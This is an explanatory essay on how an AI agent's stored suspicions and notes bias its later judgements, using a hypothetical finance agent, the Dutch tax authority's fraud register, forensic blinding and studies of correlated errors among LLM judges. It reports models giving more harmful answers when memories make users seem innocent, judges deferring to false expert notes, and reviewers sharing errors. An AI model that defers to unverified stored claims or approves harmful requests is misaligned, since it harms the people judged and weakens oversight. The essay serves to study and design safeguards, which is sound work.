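Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, measured this on 300 questions in which a stored claim contradicted evidence supplied with the question. The stored claim misled DeepSeek-V4-Pro 91.7% of the time, compared with 0% when its memory was switched off. If a finance agent behaved like this, showing it the second signature would achieve little while the old accusation remained in its context.

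An agent could correct its own memory, but only if it can tell which notes are wrong. Xie and colleagues gave their models web search and a tool for rewriting misleading notes, and first-round errors fell from 76% to 38%. On a separate set of office tasks, where the models had the rewriting tool but no search, errors fell only from 76% to 69%. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the results fit the idea that correction depends on outside information. The finance agent can check its notes against the ledger, but it can find the March payment there only if the note still identifies it.

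### Memory can also make a model too trusting

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how models responded to harmful requests when their stored memories of the user described an ordinary life of hobbies, work and plans. Across five models and five memory systems, harmful answers were 16% to 244% more common with memory than without it. The largest increase was for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 9% of requests to 31%, and the smallest was for GPT-4o-mini, from 23% to 27%.

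The researchers think that innocent memories about a user lead a model to assume an innocent motive. One model with a memory that a user went hiking treated a dangerous request as a question about campfires. Adding harmless conversations on one theme, such as money worries, mainly increased harmful answers on related subjects.

The finance agent's memory could also protect a thief. If its notes describe the officer as a helpful colleague who often works late to meet deadlines, the agent may approve a payment it should question. A company that removed old suspicions but kept old praise would bias its agent towards trust, so any limits on storage should also cover favourable notes.

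None of these experiments stored an accusation against one person and then followed how the agent judged that person's later acts. The closest is a scenario that Xie and colleagues call "customer malice overgeneralization", in which a shop assistant relies on forum posts claiming that customers who return many goods are cheats, and writes a rule refusing refunds to anyone with a return rate above 15%. The rule stores a suspicion about a class of customers rather than one person, and the user asked for it. Kaneko and colleagues did follow false beliefs about individuals, but on matters such as insurance. The other studies are only analogous, since they tested leaks, outdated facts, preferences and harmless memories.

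### The Dutch tax authority's fraud register

The better evidence on stored accusations against real people comes from a database that human officials ran. From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority recorded suspicions in the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud-signal register. In its 2021 report on the register, *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)*, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) counted about half a million entries on at least 244,273 people.

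Some of those people had committed fraud, and others were only suspected of it. The entries came from members of the public, the police, local councils and the tax authority's own fraud-detection algorithms. NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist* reports that an anonymous tip from an angry neighbour or a jealous ex could be enough for an entry. Each entry consisted of the person's citizen number, a few fields, a large free-text box and sometimes an attachment.

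Ministers told parliament in 2020 that these signals ranged from a tip about possible fraud to established fraud. The register blurred that difference. In one of its tables, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) found that staff had ticked the "fraud" box for 46.9% of entries, and it concluded that they sometimes labelled a person a fraudster without a proper investigation.

When staff investigated a signal, they usually did not enter the result in the register, so the suspicion remained even if they had found no fraud. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 listed people are cheats. Staff investigate 500 people chosen at random, confirm 100 cases and clear 400 people. If nobody records the results, a colleague who knows the overall rate will still assume that every listed person has a 20% chance of being a cheat, including the 400 already cleared.

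The entries also lasted a long time. The tax authority had copied signals from an older system and did not erase them, so some dated from 2000. People could not easily object, because most did not know they were on the list, even when an entry had prompted the tax authority to question them.

A listing could bring closer checks, financial consequences and stigma. Officials consulted the register when assessing tax returns and benefit applications, collecting debts and investigating crimes. They also used it in some models that estimated the risk of fraud by business owners. Since the register contained the results of other algorithms, a suspicion raised by one program could be used as evidence in another. Closer checks would also turn up more of a listed person's ordinary mistakes. Suspicion could have reinforced itself in these ways, but the design of the register does not show how often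 it did.

In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), €750,000 of this was for incorrect and obsolete information and €250,000 was for keeping the data far too long. The largest part, €1 million, was for having no legal basis for the register. The data protection authority's chairman, quoted in the Associated Press's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022), said 270,000 people were listed and called the consequences of wrong labels "dire".

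According to the fining decision by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the responsible minister did not dispute the facts. The tax authority was still under intensified supervision in March 2026, when the regulator reassessed how the tax authority organises privacy protection (*Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst*, 2026).

### Keeping observations apart from conclusions

FSV's free-text box let staff mix what they had seen with what they suspected. A company can instead give its agent separate fields for observations and suspicions. The first might contain "Payment to new supplier, 12 March, approved by the finance chief, no second signature in the payment folder", and the second "Possible breach of the two-signature rule, not yet explained". The agent can revise the suspicions but not the observations, and it writes each new summary from the observations, never from an older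 summary. That would break the chain of summaries that ended in "a history of bypassing controls" and keep a record of the events for later reassessment.

The agent shouldn't necessarily have every detail in front of it all the time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found more failures in memory systems that often retrieved summaries than in those that retrieved original text. But in Guo and colleagues' tests, a system that stores relatively abstract memories weakened safety the least for four of the five models. The two groups measured different failures, and vivid details may give a model more material for a story. A reasonable compromise is to store the full observation but retrieve it only when the agent is assessing something related to it.

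### Recording source and confidence

A useful entry also records who observed the event, in which document and on what date, how certain they were, and which later notes rely on it. The links to later notes matter most for corrections. When the second signature turns up, software can follow them from the March entry to the April summary and the September profile, then rebuild both without that entry. The links also help an agent avoid counting the same observation twice.

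Labels are a less reliable way to make a model discount what it reads. Liu and Ding had a model assess each stored memory and then sorted the admitted ones under headings, including one for uncertain information. When a stored claim contradicted the evidence, it still misled the answering model 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 91.7% for unsorted notes. Sorting worked much better on factual questions where a user's preference might distort the answer, cutting errors from 45% to about 20%.

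Leaving notes out reduced failures more than annotating them did. In a separate test with 200 requests, Liu and Ding kept irrelevant memories in the context and instructed the model to acknowledge but not adopt them, and 42.5% of the answers failed. When they removed the memories with low influence scores, 25% failed. However, with their two main selection methods, the model ignored a useful preference in 20% to 22% of cases, up from about 15%.

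It therefore seems better to have software act on the confidence label than to rely on the model to do so. The software can withhold an unconfirmed entry from the model unless the entry is linked to the new event, as it would be if the officer paid the March supplier again.

The company should also control how the agent talks about a flag. Kaneko and colleagues told their assistants not to state or presuppose personal attributes unless the user raised them. These mentions fell from 54% of responses to 12%, and the record revealed about as little as it did without memory. The answers stayed just as helpful. A similar rule would stop the finance agent from writing "since you skipped the second signature" before anyone had established that the officer had skipped it.

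### Letting the person see and answer the note

The officer may know something the agent can't find, such as which folder contains the signature. Suppose 80% of honest officers with a flag like this could produce a valid written explanation from the second signatory, and 10% of thieves could produce a convincing fake. With these invented figures, receiving a convincing document would lower the probability of theft from 5.7% to about 0.8% (a likelihood ratio of one eighth), and not receiving one would raise it to about 21% (a ratio of 90% to 20%, or 4.5). Asking for the explanation can move the estimate in either direction, unlike searching for more late logins.

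A bare denial is much weaker evidence, because people who steal also deny it. The agent should store the reply beside the observation, in the officer's own words, and record whether anyone has checked it. It should not treat silence as an admission. Kaneko and colleagues' results suggest that this requires an explicit "no answer received" field, since assistants otherwise tend to treat an uncorrected assumption as a fact.

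Telling a thief about a flag gives the thief time to destroy evidence. That risk can justify a delay while the company copies its ledgers and contacts the supplier, but not the permanent secrecy of FSV, in which people could not challenge an entry because they did not know it existed. A company could set a date by which it must either tell the officer or have a named person approve a further delay.

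### Expiry dates and patient wrongdoers

An expiry date limits how long an unresolved flag can affect a person. The memory system that kept only recent material did best in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests, which supports expiry, although the tests covered leaks and outdated facts rather than accusations. Expiry is also fairer because old flags are harder to answer. A missing signature is no weaker as evidence after a year, but by then the second signatory may have left the company, and people may have forgotten why they did things.

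The drawback is that a thief can wait for the notes to expire. Suppose they expire after 12 months and the officer sends the March supplier a second payment in the thirteenth month. The agent treats this as an ordinary repeat payment and leaves the probability of theft at 1%, even though the two payments together should raise it to 15.4%.

The gap can be larger over several years. Suppose the officer makes two first payments to new suppliers each year, one with a second signature and one without. With the earlier rates of missing signatures, the unsigned payment has a ratio of 6 and the signed one a ratio of 70% to 95%, or about 0.74. An agent that remembers only the last year would put the probability of theft at about 4%. An agent that remembers four years would put it at about 79%, if each missing signature were independent of the others.

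This is a strong objection to deleting the company's records, but the agent's note can expire while the payments stay in the ledger. Once a year, a program could count unsigned payments for every officer, including those nobody suspects, and compare them with the signed ones. This would find the patient thief without requiring the agent to remember a suspicion about one person through a year of unrelated logins. It would miss misconduct that leaves no trace in the ledger, so letting the note expire would still have a drawback.

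How long a flag should last depends on the harm it concerns. A threat to kill someone justifies keeping a flag longer than a missing signature does.

The company must also decide what can extend the March flag's expiry date. If any new suspicious note can, then the late login, the deleted thread and the rest will keep renewing the flag indefinitely, and the expiry date won't stop suspicion from reinforcing itself. Only an event with a documented link to the original payment should extend the flag.

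## Judging an event again without the flag

Blind re-assessment means judging an event again without access to the flag or to earlier verdicts. If an agent stores "logged in at 02:10" separately from its suspicions, the company can also use this safeguard. It can give that fact alone to a judge that has never seen the March note and ask how suspicious the login is.

A judge told to ignore a flag they have already read has to guess what they would have thought without it. Studies of hindsight bias show that people who know a fact can't accurately reconstruct what they would have believed without it, even when they try. With a language model, a company can avoid this guess by asking the same model the question in a new context that leaves out the flag.

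### Why asking a model to forget doesn't work

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches. They used 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, and varied the person's race and gender. Another version of each scenario mentioned neither. This version showed what the model decides when it really doesn't know the person's race or gender, so the researchers could measure how far its other answers were from that decision.

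| What the model received | Qwen2.5 7B: distance from blind answer | GPT-4.1: distance from blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| The person's race and gender | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The same, with an instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The same, with an instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full scenario, then a redacted copy to judge instead | 3.81 | 7.25 |

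The distances are in log-odds, so a distance of 1 means the odds of a "yes" changed by a factor of about 2.7. The answer may stay the same if the model was already very sure.

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions did make the models treat the groups somewhat more alike, and with the redacted copy the researchers could no longer detect a difference between groups. But the models' decisions changed for everybody. Qwen, for example, became much more likely to say yes when told to answer as if it didn't know. The blind scenarios didn't include these instructions, so the extra wording may explain part of the difference. A finance agent told to ignore the March note might similarly overcorrect and approve a payment it would question from anyone else.

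The researchers then gave each model the answer from a fresh copy of itself that had received only the redacted scenario. Both models mostly adopted that answer. This method brought their answers closer to the blind ones than any other method did, and no group had a significant advantage.

The models didn't always accept the blind answer, though. In a second experiment, a user described both sides of a dispute, such as a quarrel with a roommate about dishes, and asked whose side the model would take. GPT-4.1 adopted its blind copy's verdict 79% of the time overall, 83% when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. A finance agent free to overrule a blind verdict might likewise do so more often when the verdict favours the officer. The company could still see this, because both answers would be on file.

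Models were also poor at hiding information from themselves. GPT-4.1 and Qwen were told to ignore race and gender and given a tool for consulting a fresh copy of themselves, but neither used it in more than about a third of cases. When GPT-4.1 did use it, it never named the person's race or gender, but it left in a "he" or "she" up to 33% of the time. Qwen left in one of these pronouns up to 78% of the time. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should therefore remove the flag.

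Race and gender should not affect a loan decision, so the blind answer was the right target in these scenarios. The March note is relevant to theft, so for the finance agent the blind answer is the right target only when judging how much an unrelated event adds to the evidence.

### What a warning can do

A warning would be easier to use than a second context if it worked. Kapetanovic and colleagues, who found that random earlier scores lowered the grades models gave, tried two instructions on GPT-4.1. The first was to disregard earlier scores and revision details, and the second was to assess each criterion step by step, with evidence, before deciding. They tested both on a summary-scoring task and on the 219 marketing messages to which they had attached wrong labels.

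| Instruction | Change in the summary's score when an earlier score was visible | Accuracy on messages without a label | Accuracy with a wrong label | Correct verdicts switched to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Warning | −0.46 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 |
| Step by step | −0.63 | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 |

The warning removed the average loss of accuracy on the messages, with a margin of error of about five points either way, although a few verdicts still switched to the wrong label. It did not reduce the drop in the summary's score, but the size of the earlier score stopped mattering, and a 1.0 now lowered the summary's score about as much as a 3.9 did. This part of the test used only one text, too few to show how often warnings fail.

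Step-by-step reasoning made the drop in score larger, but it helped on the 222 messages that an older model had misclassified. With the old label visible, reasoning raised the share that GPT-4.1 corrected from 11.3% to 22.5%. With the label hidden, it raised the share from 21.6% to 36.9%, so reasoning and hiding the label worked better together than either did alone.

Brown and colleagues tested four safeguards on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using their false notes from a supposed expert:

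- A one-line guard told the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion.
- A checklist made the judge work out the task's requirements and cite something it had observed for each.
- A short set of rules, which the researchers distilled from the judge's past work, told it to verify claims and not to trust them.
- A second pass overturned any "fail" verdict that cited no specific failure.

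In this part of the study, the notes overturned 18% of Sonnet's correct verdicts when it had no safeguard, compared with 11% in the main experiment. The last column of the table applies the measured rates to 1,000 verdicts, assuming 747 were initially correct (Sonnet's ordinary accuracy) and that a note contradicted every one.

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Net change in correct verdicts per 1,000 |
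|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −58 |
| One-line guard | 5% | 12% | −7 |
| Checklist | 16% | 19% | −72 |
| Distilled rules | 8% | 13% | −27 |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | −47 |

The guard worked best, leaving Sonnet almost as accurate as if it had never seen a note. But it worked by making Sonnet discount good and bad notes alike, and more than half of the corrections were lost. The checklist produced worse results than using no safeguard. It demanded more evidence, which probably addressed the wrong problem, because Sonnet usually had the right evidence already and deferred to the expert anyway.

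The researchers wrote the guard and the rules knowing what kind of note the judge would be given. They expect a safeguard written without that knowledge to do worse.

### How forensic laboratories hide the suspect

Forensic scientists can't open a fresh context, so they have tried to control what an examiner learns and when. *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008), a letter from 11 specialists, proposed a procedure for DNA laboratories. Crime-scene DNA can be hard to read because it may be degraded or come from several people, and an analyst who has seen a suspect's profile may find it in an unclear sample. The procedure works like this:

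1. A case manager who knows the whole case decides what to test. The analyst learns nothing about the suspects.
2. The analyst reads the crime-scene sample and records which genetic variants it contains, how many people contributed, and whether the test might have missed anything. The analyst also writes down which variants would rule a person in or out.
3. The laboratory reveals the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and the analyst records what remains unexplained.
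4. The laboratory calculates what share of the population would fit the unexplained part.
5. Only then does the analyst compare the suspects' profiles.

The fourth step fixes the strength of a match before anyone knows whether there is one. If one person in 1,000 would fit the criteria, an innocent suspect has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting them, so a match has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. If the analyst could change the criteria after seeing the suspect's profile, an innocent suspect's chance of fitting would be higher and the true ratio lower, but the reported ratio would still be 1,000.

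The 2008 procedure let analysts revise their first reading as often as they liked if they recorded each change. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that a record makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. But a suspect's profile can also alert an analyst to a real oversight, so banning changes would preserve mistakes. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, limits changes instead. A laboratory could cap the number of changes or allow additions but no deletions. It could also have analysts rate their confidence in each part of the first reading, then let them change the doubtful parts but require a blind review before anyone changes a part that had seemed certain.

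Dror and Kukucka's *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (2021) extended the idea to expert decisions in general, because the order in which people see information can change their conclusions. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* summarises the method, experts receive only what is relevant to their task, start with the evidence itself, and then receive further information in an order that depends on how biasing, objective and relevant it is. In an example from *Biased and Biasing*, a detective would watch the camera footage before reading what witnesses said. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a worksheet for applying the method. The worksheet should also let judges and juries see whether an analyst's opinion changed along the way.

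Some practitioners were unconvinced. The biologist Jeffrey Wells replied to the 2008 letter that, because nobody knew how often this bias affected DNA work, nobody could tell whether the reform had helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, checked the studies cited in the letter's defence. By his count, half had tested only students, and one study of 180 mental health experts had found no significant bias. He warned that fixing a problem before understanding it could create a worse one.

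The authors replied that one group of Ostrum's "students" had been 12 trained handwriting examiners, four of them qualified to testify in court. Miller's 1984 experiment with these examiners is also the most direct test of shielding in the exchange. Six examiners received three forged cheques, one suspect's handwriting and potentially biasing information about the case. Four wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed the cheques, one was undecided and one correctly cleared the suspect. The other six received the same cheques without the information, and all of them reached the right answer.

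If the two procedures were equally good, chance would produce a split that lopsided only about once in 130 experiments. But the shielded examiners also received handwriting from three suspects instead of one. Comparing several suspects may itself make an examiner more careful, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from hiding the case information.

Later research has largely answered Ostrum's doubt about whether the bias exists. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko that found evidence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. In a recent experiment, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants thought an innocent person's face looked more like the culprit's when they had read that this person had committed similar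 crimes, although the researchers had assigned that history at random. Wells's point is harder to answer, because evidence that a bias exists doesn't show that a laboratory has removed it.

Examiners also worry about losing information they need, and AAFS (2010), a conference abstract from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, attributes some of the resistance to blind testing to this fear. Krane and colleagues' case manager is partly a response to it, because the case manager knows the full story and chooses the tests. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, surveyed examiners around the world because some appeared to think blind testing was unnecessary.

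### A fresh context for every event

Temkit recommends judging each item in its own conversation, without the history, when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. Even balanced histories shifted verdicts, so a company can't make a shared conversation safe by arranging its items carefully. At the rate Temkit measured, judging 10,000 items with a history would change about 1,500 verdicts.

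Fresh contexts cost more because providers discount text that a model has recently processed, and a new conversation loses much of that discount. If a company can't afford a fresh context for every item, Temkit suggests reserving them for items on which the model is unsure and ordering the rest so that likely passes and likely failures alternate. In Temkit's test, the alternating order prevented any steady drift, but the verdicts as a whole still differed from those given in fresh conversations.

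For the finance agent the cost is trivial. Judging six events five times each takes 30 short requests.

### A procedure for the finance agent

Nobody has tested sequential unmasking on an agent with a suspicion file, but the forensic steps translate fairly directly.

1. A program takes each event from the log of observations. It removes the officer's name, the flag, all earlier verdicts and words such as "irregular". It also adds similar events from officers nobody suspects, so that being asked about an event is not a hint in itself.
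2. The model judges each event in a fresh context, with no access to the agent's memory or case files. It estimates how often an honest officer would do this and how often a thief would, and it rates its confidence. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives the likelihood ratio. The program repeats this several times and takes the middle value.
3. The program locks the ratios so that the agent can't edit them.
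4. The agent now sees the flag and checks whether any event has a documented link to it.
5. If there is a link, the agent proposes a new ratio beside the old one and names the connecting fact. A change to a ratio that the model had been confident about needs a person's approval.
6. The program multiplies the prior odds by the flag's ratio and by each event's final ratio, using each number once.

Suppose the officer also paid the March supplier again in May, and the model's blind estimates for the other events are slightly off.

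| Event | Blind ratio | Final ratio | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night login | 1.0 | 1.0 | No connecting fact |
| Deleted chat thread | 1.2 | 1.2 | No connecting fact |
| Hurried invoice | 1.0 | 1.0 | Different supplier |
| Forwarded file | 1.1 | 1.1 | No connecting fact |
| Changed approval limit | 0.9 | 0.9 | Doesn't apply to the March supplier |
| Second payment | 1.0 | 3.0 | Same supplier as in March |

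The six final ratios multiply to about 3.6. Together with the ratio of 6 for the missing signature, they turn odds of 1 to 99 into about 21 to 99, an 18% probability of theft. The correct figure is 15.4%. An agent that treated each of the five ambiguous events as twice as likely for a thief as for an innocent person would have reached 85%.

The blind estimates contain errors too, but there is no reason to expect them to be biased against this particular officer. If the model rates late logins as more suspicious than they are, it will do so for the unsuspected officers too, and the company can correct the ratio for everyone.

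The locked ratios also help if someone finds the second signature in October. The program removes the ratio of 6 and undoes the change that depended on it, so the second payment's ratio returns to 1.0. The probability of theft falls to 1.2%, whereas an agent that had stored five suspicious readings would still put it at 24%.

### Fraud that shows only as a pattern

Under Krane and colleagues' rule that an analyst must interpret each item independently of the others, the analyst can miss accounting fraud that shows only across several items. Suppose payments over $10,000 need extra approval, and the officer pays one supplier nine invoices of between $9,500 and $9,900 in three months. Each invoice is ordinary by itself, so a blind judge gives each a ratio of about 1, and the product of the nine ratios is also about 1. But together the invoices suggest that someone split a large bill to avoid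 the extra approval. If 2% of honest officers and 20% of thieves have such a run in a given year, the run has a ratio of 10, which raises the probability that an unflagged officer is a thief from 1% to about 9%.

The judge can see this without knowing about the flag, as long as all nine payments are presented as one item with no name attached. Blind re-assessment should hide the suspicion but keep the facts needed to understand the event.

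An agent that already suspects the officer should not decide which events belong together. The officer's six events since March could form 57 different groups of two or more, and the agent could probably find one that resembles a plot. A program can avoid this by applying the same grouping rules, such as "payments to one supplier just below the limit", to every officer's records.

Fixed rules will miss types of fraud that nobody has thought of. An investigator who knows everything about the case may be the only one to spot them, so the company should let investigators propose new patterns. It can then test each proposed pattern by counting how many officers who aren't under suspicion have it in their records. If a third of them do, the pattern is weak evidence, however suspicious it looked in the suspected officer's file.

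### Events that identify the person or make no sense alone

Sometimes the event itself reveals what the redaction was meant to hide. Dror, Thompson and colleagues give the example of handwriting and voice samples, in which the words can bias an examiner who only needs the shapes or sounds. Similarly, a company has only one chief financial officer, so "approved the annual budget" identifies that person even without a name. Removing the officer's rank would hide the identity, but it could also make the judgement less accurate, because changing an approval limit may be routine for a chief financial officer and alarming for a junior clerk.

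This matters less for a model than for a colleague, who may recognise the officer and remember the rumours. A model in a fresh context can identify the finance chief without having any information about the March payment. The program can therefore leave in the rank and concentrate on blocking the model's access to the flag, including through its search tools. The exception is someone whose alleged misconduct was in the news, since the model's training data may include it.

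Other events can't be understood without their background. An email saying "same arrangement as last time" means nothing to a judge who doesn't know what happened last time. For these events, the program can follow the forensic practice of revealing information in stages. The judge first records what it can make of the email. It then receives the earlier event as a bare fact ("payment to this supplier on 12 March, no second signature on file") and records a second ratio. The judge sees the agent's opinion of that payment last, if at all. *Operation makalu air crash* recommends the same order for identifying the dead from their teeth, with the more objective records first and strongly biasing details, such as a known gap between the front teeth, later.

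### Remove the flag or teach the judge to weigh it?

Brown and colleagues reject hiding earlier verdicts as a general solution and call for "calibration, not censorship". They want a judge that treats an earlier verdict as a claim to check and believes it only if its own investigation agrees. About a third of the corrections in their experiment came from a decisive check that the judge had skipped when it had no note, so hiding the note would lose those corrections. Kapetanovic and colleagues instead call leaving out irrelevant details the direct safeguard, but the earlier scores in their experiment were random, so hiding them loses no information.

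Which side is right depends on how accurate the flags are. The one-line guard prevented 13 harmful changes for every 100 correct verdicts that a note contradicted, and 18 helpful changes for every 100 wrong ones. If those rates held elsewhere, the guard would improve accuracy as long as fewer than about 42% of the contradicted verdicts were wrong; in the experiment, about 25% were. In a company whose flags were usually right when they disagreed with the agent, the guard would reduce accuracy.

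Models may be able to learn to weigh flags, since the best models in Shao and colleagues' tests weighed overlapping reports almost perfectly. But those models had information about how the reports depended on one another, which an agent with a case file often has to work out. Brown and colleagues call it an open problem to build a safeguard that keeps the good corrections and drops the bad ones. Training such a safeguard would require many cases in which the company knows both what the flag alleged and what the person did, and few companies have that for theft by finance chiefs. A judge trained where most flags were right would also give them too much weight in a company where most were wrong, whereas someone using the blind procedure could lower the flag's ratio.

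The blind procedure doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because the agent decides whether an event is linked to the flag after it has seen the flag. A suspicious agent could claim that the deleted chat thread probably concerned the March supplier. Requiring a documented fact blocks that claim unless someone recovers the messages, even if the claim is true.

The two approaches can be combined. The agent can use the flag to choose what to investigate, such as whether the March supplier has premises, and then weigh the finding in a fresh context that doesn't include the flag. That would keep most of the benefit of better investigation. The agent could still find more ordinary irregularities in the officer's records simply because it searched them harder, so the company should run the same search on a few officers nobody suspects and compare the results.

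## What makes a second review independent

A judge with a fresh context doesn't see the earlier flag, but if it runs on the same model as the agent, it may still misread an event the way the agent did. If the model treats late logins as more suspicious than they are, both the agent and the judge will make that mistake. Two reviews are independent only if their errors have different causes, and having two reviewers doesn't guarantee that. In the Mayfield case, three FBI examiners agreed on a fingerprint match that turned out to be wrong.

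Suppose two reviewers each wrongly accuse 10% of the innocent people they assess. If their errors are independent, both will accuse the same innocent person in 10% of 10%, or 1%, of cases. If their errors are correlated, the rate is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each reviewer's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. In other words, once the first reviewer has accused an innocent person, the second does the same 55% of the time instead of 10%.

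The correlation between reviewers' errors also determines how much evidence a second accusation adds. If each reviewer accuses 70% of thieves and 10% of honest people, one accusation has a likelihood ratio of 7, and two independent accusations have a ratio of 49. If the reviewers' errors correlate at 0.5 for both thieves and honest people, two accusations have a ratio of only about 11. The second accusation then multiplies the odds of guilt by about 1.5 instead of 7.

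### What two reviewers can share

| What they share | How both could wrong the finance chief |
|---|---|
| The case file | Neither sees the folder that contains the second signature |
| The first verdict | The second reviewer reads "suspicious" and defers to it |
| The model | Both are copies of a model that overrates late logins |
| The training data | Two different models have learned from the same articles that late logins are a sign of fraud |
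| The incentive | The company rewards both for the number of frauds they report |

The evidence itself can also mislead everyone, as the resemblance between the Madrid fingerprint and Mayfield's may have done. Replacing the reviewer doesn't fix this, so somebody has to find different evidence, for instance by phoning the second signatory.

### Different models often make the same mistakes

A second review by a model from another company may still repeat the first model's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On another with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with an expected 13%.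 Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on job applicants. Twenty firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the agreement was error. But an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on the next model to rank them higher.

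*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an experiment in which nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. On the first of three datasets, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

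Some of these shared errors may be differences of convention. Models that all read "contradicts" more broadly than most people do will be marked wrong on the same items. Kohli also reports that the best single judge matched or beat the panel, but a company choosing a judge in advance wouldn't know which one was best.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the newest measurements, which cover stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were asked to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula above gives nearly the same ratio. With an error rate of 8%, two independent judges would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases, while two judges with a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong in about 4.8%, or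 about 7.5 times as often. The three models provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

The correlation between leading models from different companies averaged 0.42, close to the 0.40 between three of Google's own models. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07. Combining six leading models with five small ones doubled the number of effectively independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. A second reviewer therefore needs to be accurate as well as independent. If a reviewer decides by tossing a coin, their errors are independent of everyone else's, but their verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it provides no evidence either way.

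*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a company that can run two reviews should use the same model for both or a different model for one. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from its being different. The cheapest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better alone than Opus 4.6. Song also had no raw output for the same-model reviews, which makes that half of the comparison harder to check.

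Kim and colleagues had models rate job applicants, but none of these studies had a model judge whether someone had done something wrong. Together, the studies suggest that agreement between two leading models about the finance chief would be stronger evidence than one model's opinion, but much weaker than two independent opinions.

### Asking the same model again

An easier option is to ask one model for several estimates and combine them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared a single estimate with the weighted average of five that the model gave in one answer. The study had 45 tests planned in advance. Some measured the biases themselves, and others measured the effect of asking for five estimates. Eleven of the 45 showed a reliable effect. Only one of these effects was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as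 meaningful, and in that case asking for five estimates made the result worse.

In that test, the model was told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by about 10 percentage points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4. The effect on anchoring also varied. An irrelevant number influenced Qwen3 8B much less when it gave five estimates, and gpt-oss-120b somewhat more, although Jhang did not formally test either difference.

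Five estimates in one answer are less independent than estimates from five reviewers, because the model produces each with the earlier ones in its context. Separate contexts fix that problem, but the estimates still come from the same parameters and can share a bias. Repeating a blind judgement and taking the middle value, as in the procedure for the finance agent, reduces random variation but doesn't remove a shared bias. If the correct ratio for a harmless login is 1 and the model's ratios scatter between 1.5 and 2.5, the middle value will be near 2.

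The second-pass audit that Brown and colleagues tried was another form of repetition. False notes still overturned 16% of correct verdicts with the audit, compared with 18% without it.

The design probably explains most of this. As Brown and colleagues describe it, the second pass had no tools, so it had to rely on the first judge's account of the evidence. It also examined only failing verdicts, so it couldn't catch a judge that had wrongly passed bad work. A judge looking for a reason to fail something can usually name one. The judge that counted "huqin" as a factual error had cited a specific failure, which was all the audit required. A reviewer who reads only the finance agent's notes would be in the same position, because the notes cite specific logins and invoices.

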